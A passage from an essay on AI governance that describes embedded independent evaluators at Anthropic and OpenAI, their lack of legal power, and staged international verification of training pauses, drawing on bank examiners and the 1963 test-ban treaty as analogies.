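Outside evaluators have begun to see that research more closely. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

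This already exists, and it is very close to the embedded inspection that Chan and colleagues propose. But METR and the others are there because the companies invited them. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a government that can order a bank to change what it does, they have no legal power to stop a training run. Redactions can also matter a great deal, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

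If their agreements covered the right information, evaluators of this kind could help show that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused, but not that Google, a developer in China or a secret government project had done so. Anthropic's offer to pause depends on that wider assurance, which no institution can yet provide.

Governments could build the system in stages. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes in which companies test verification equipment and experts try to defeat it. They also think a crisis could make rivals cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 did. Less than ten months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, though their diplomats had been working on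 a test ban since the 1950s.
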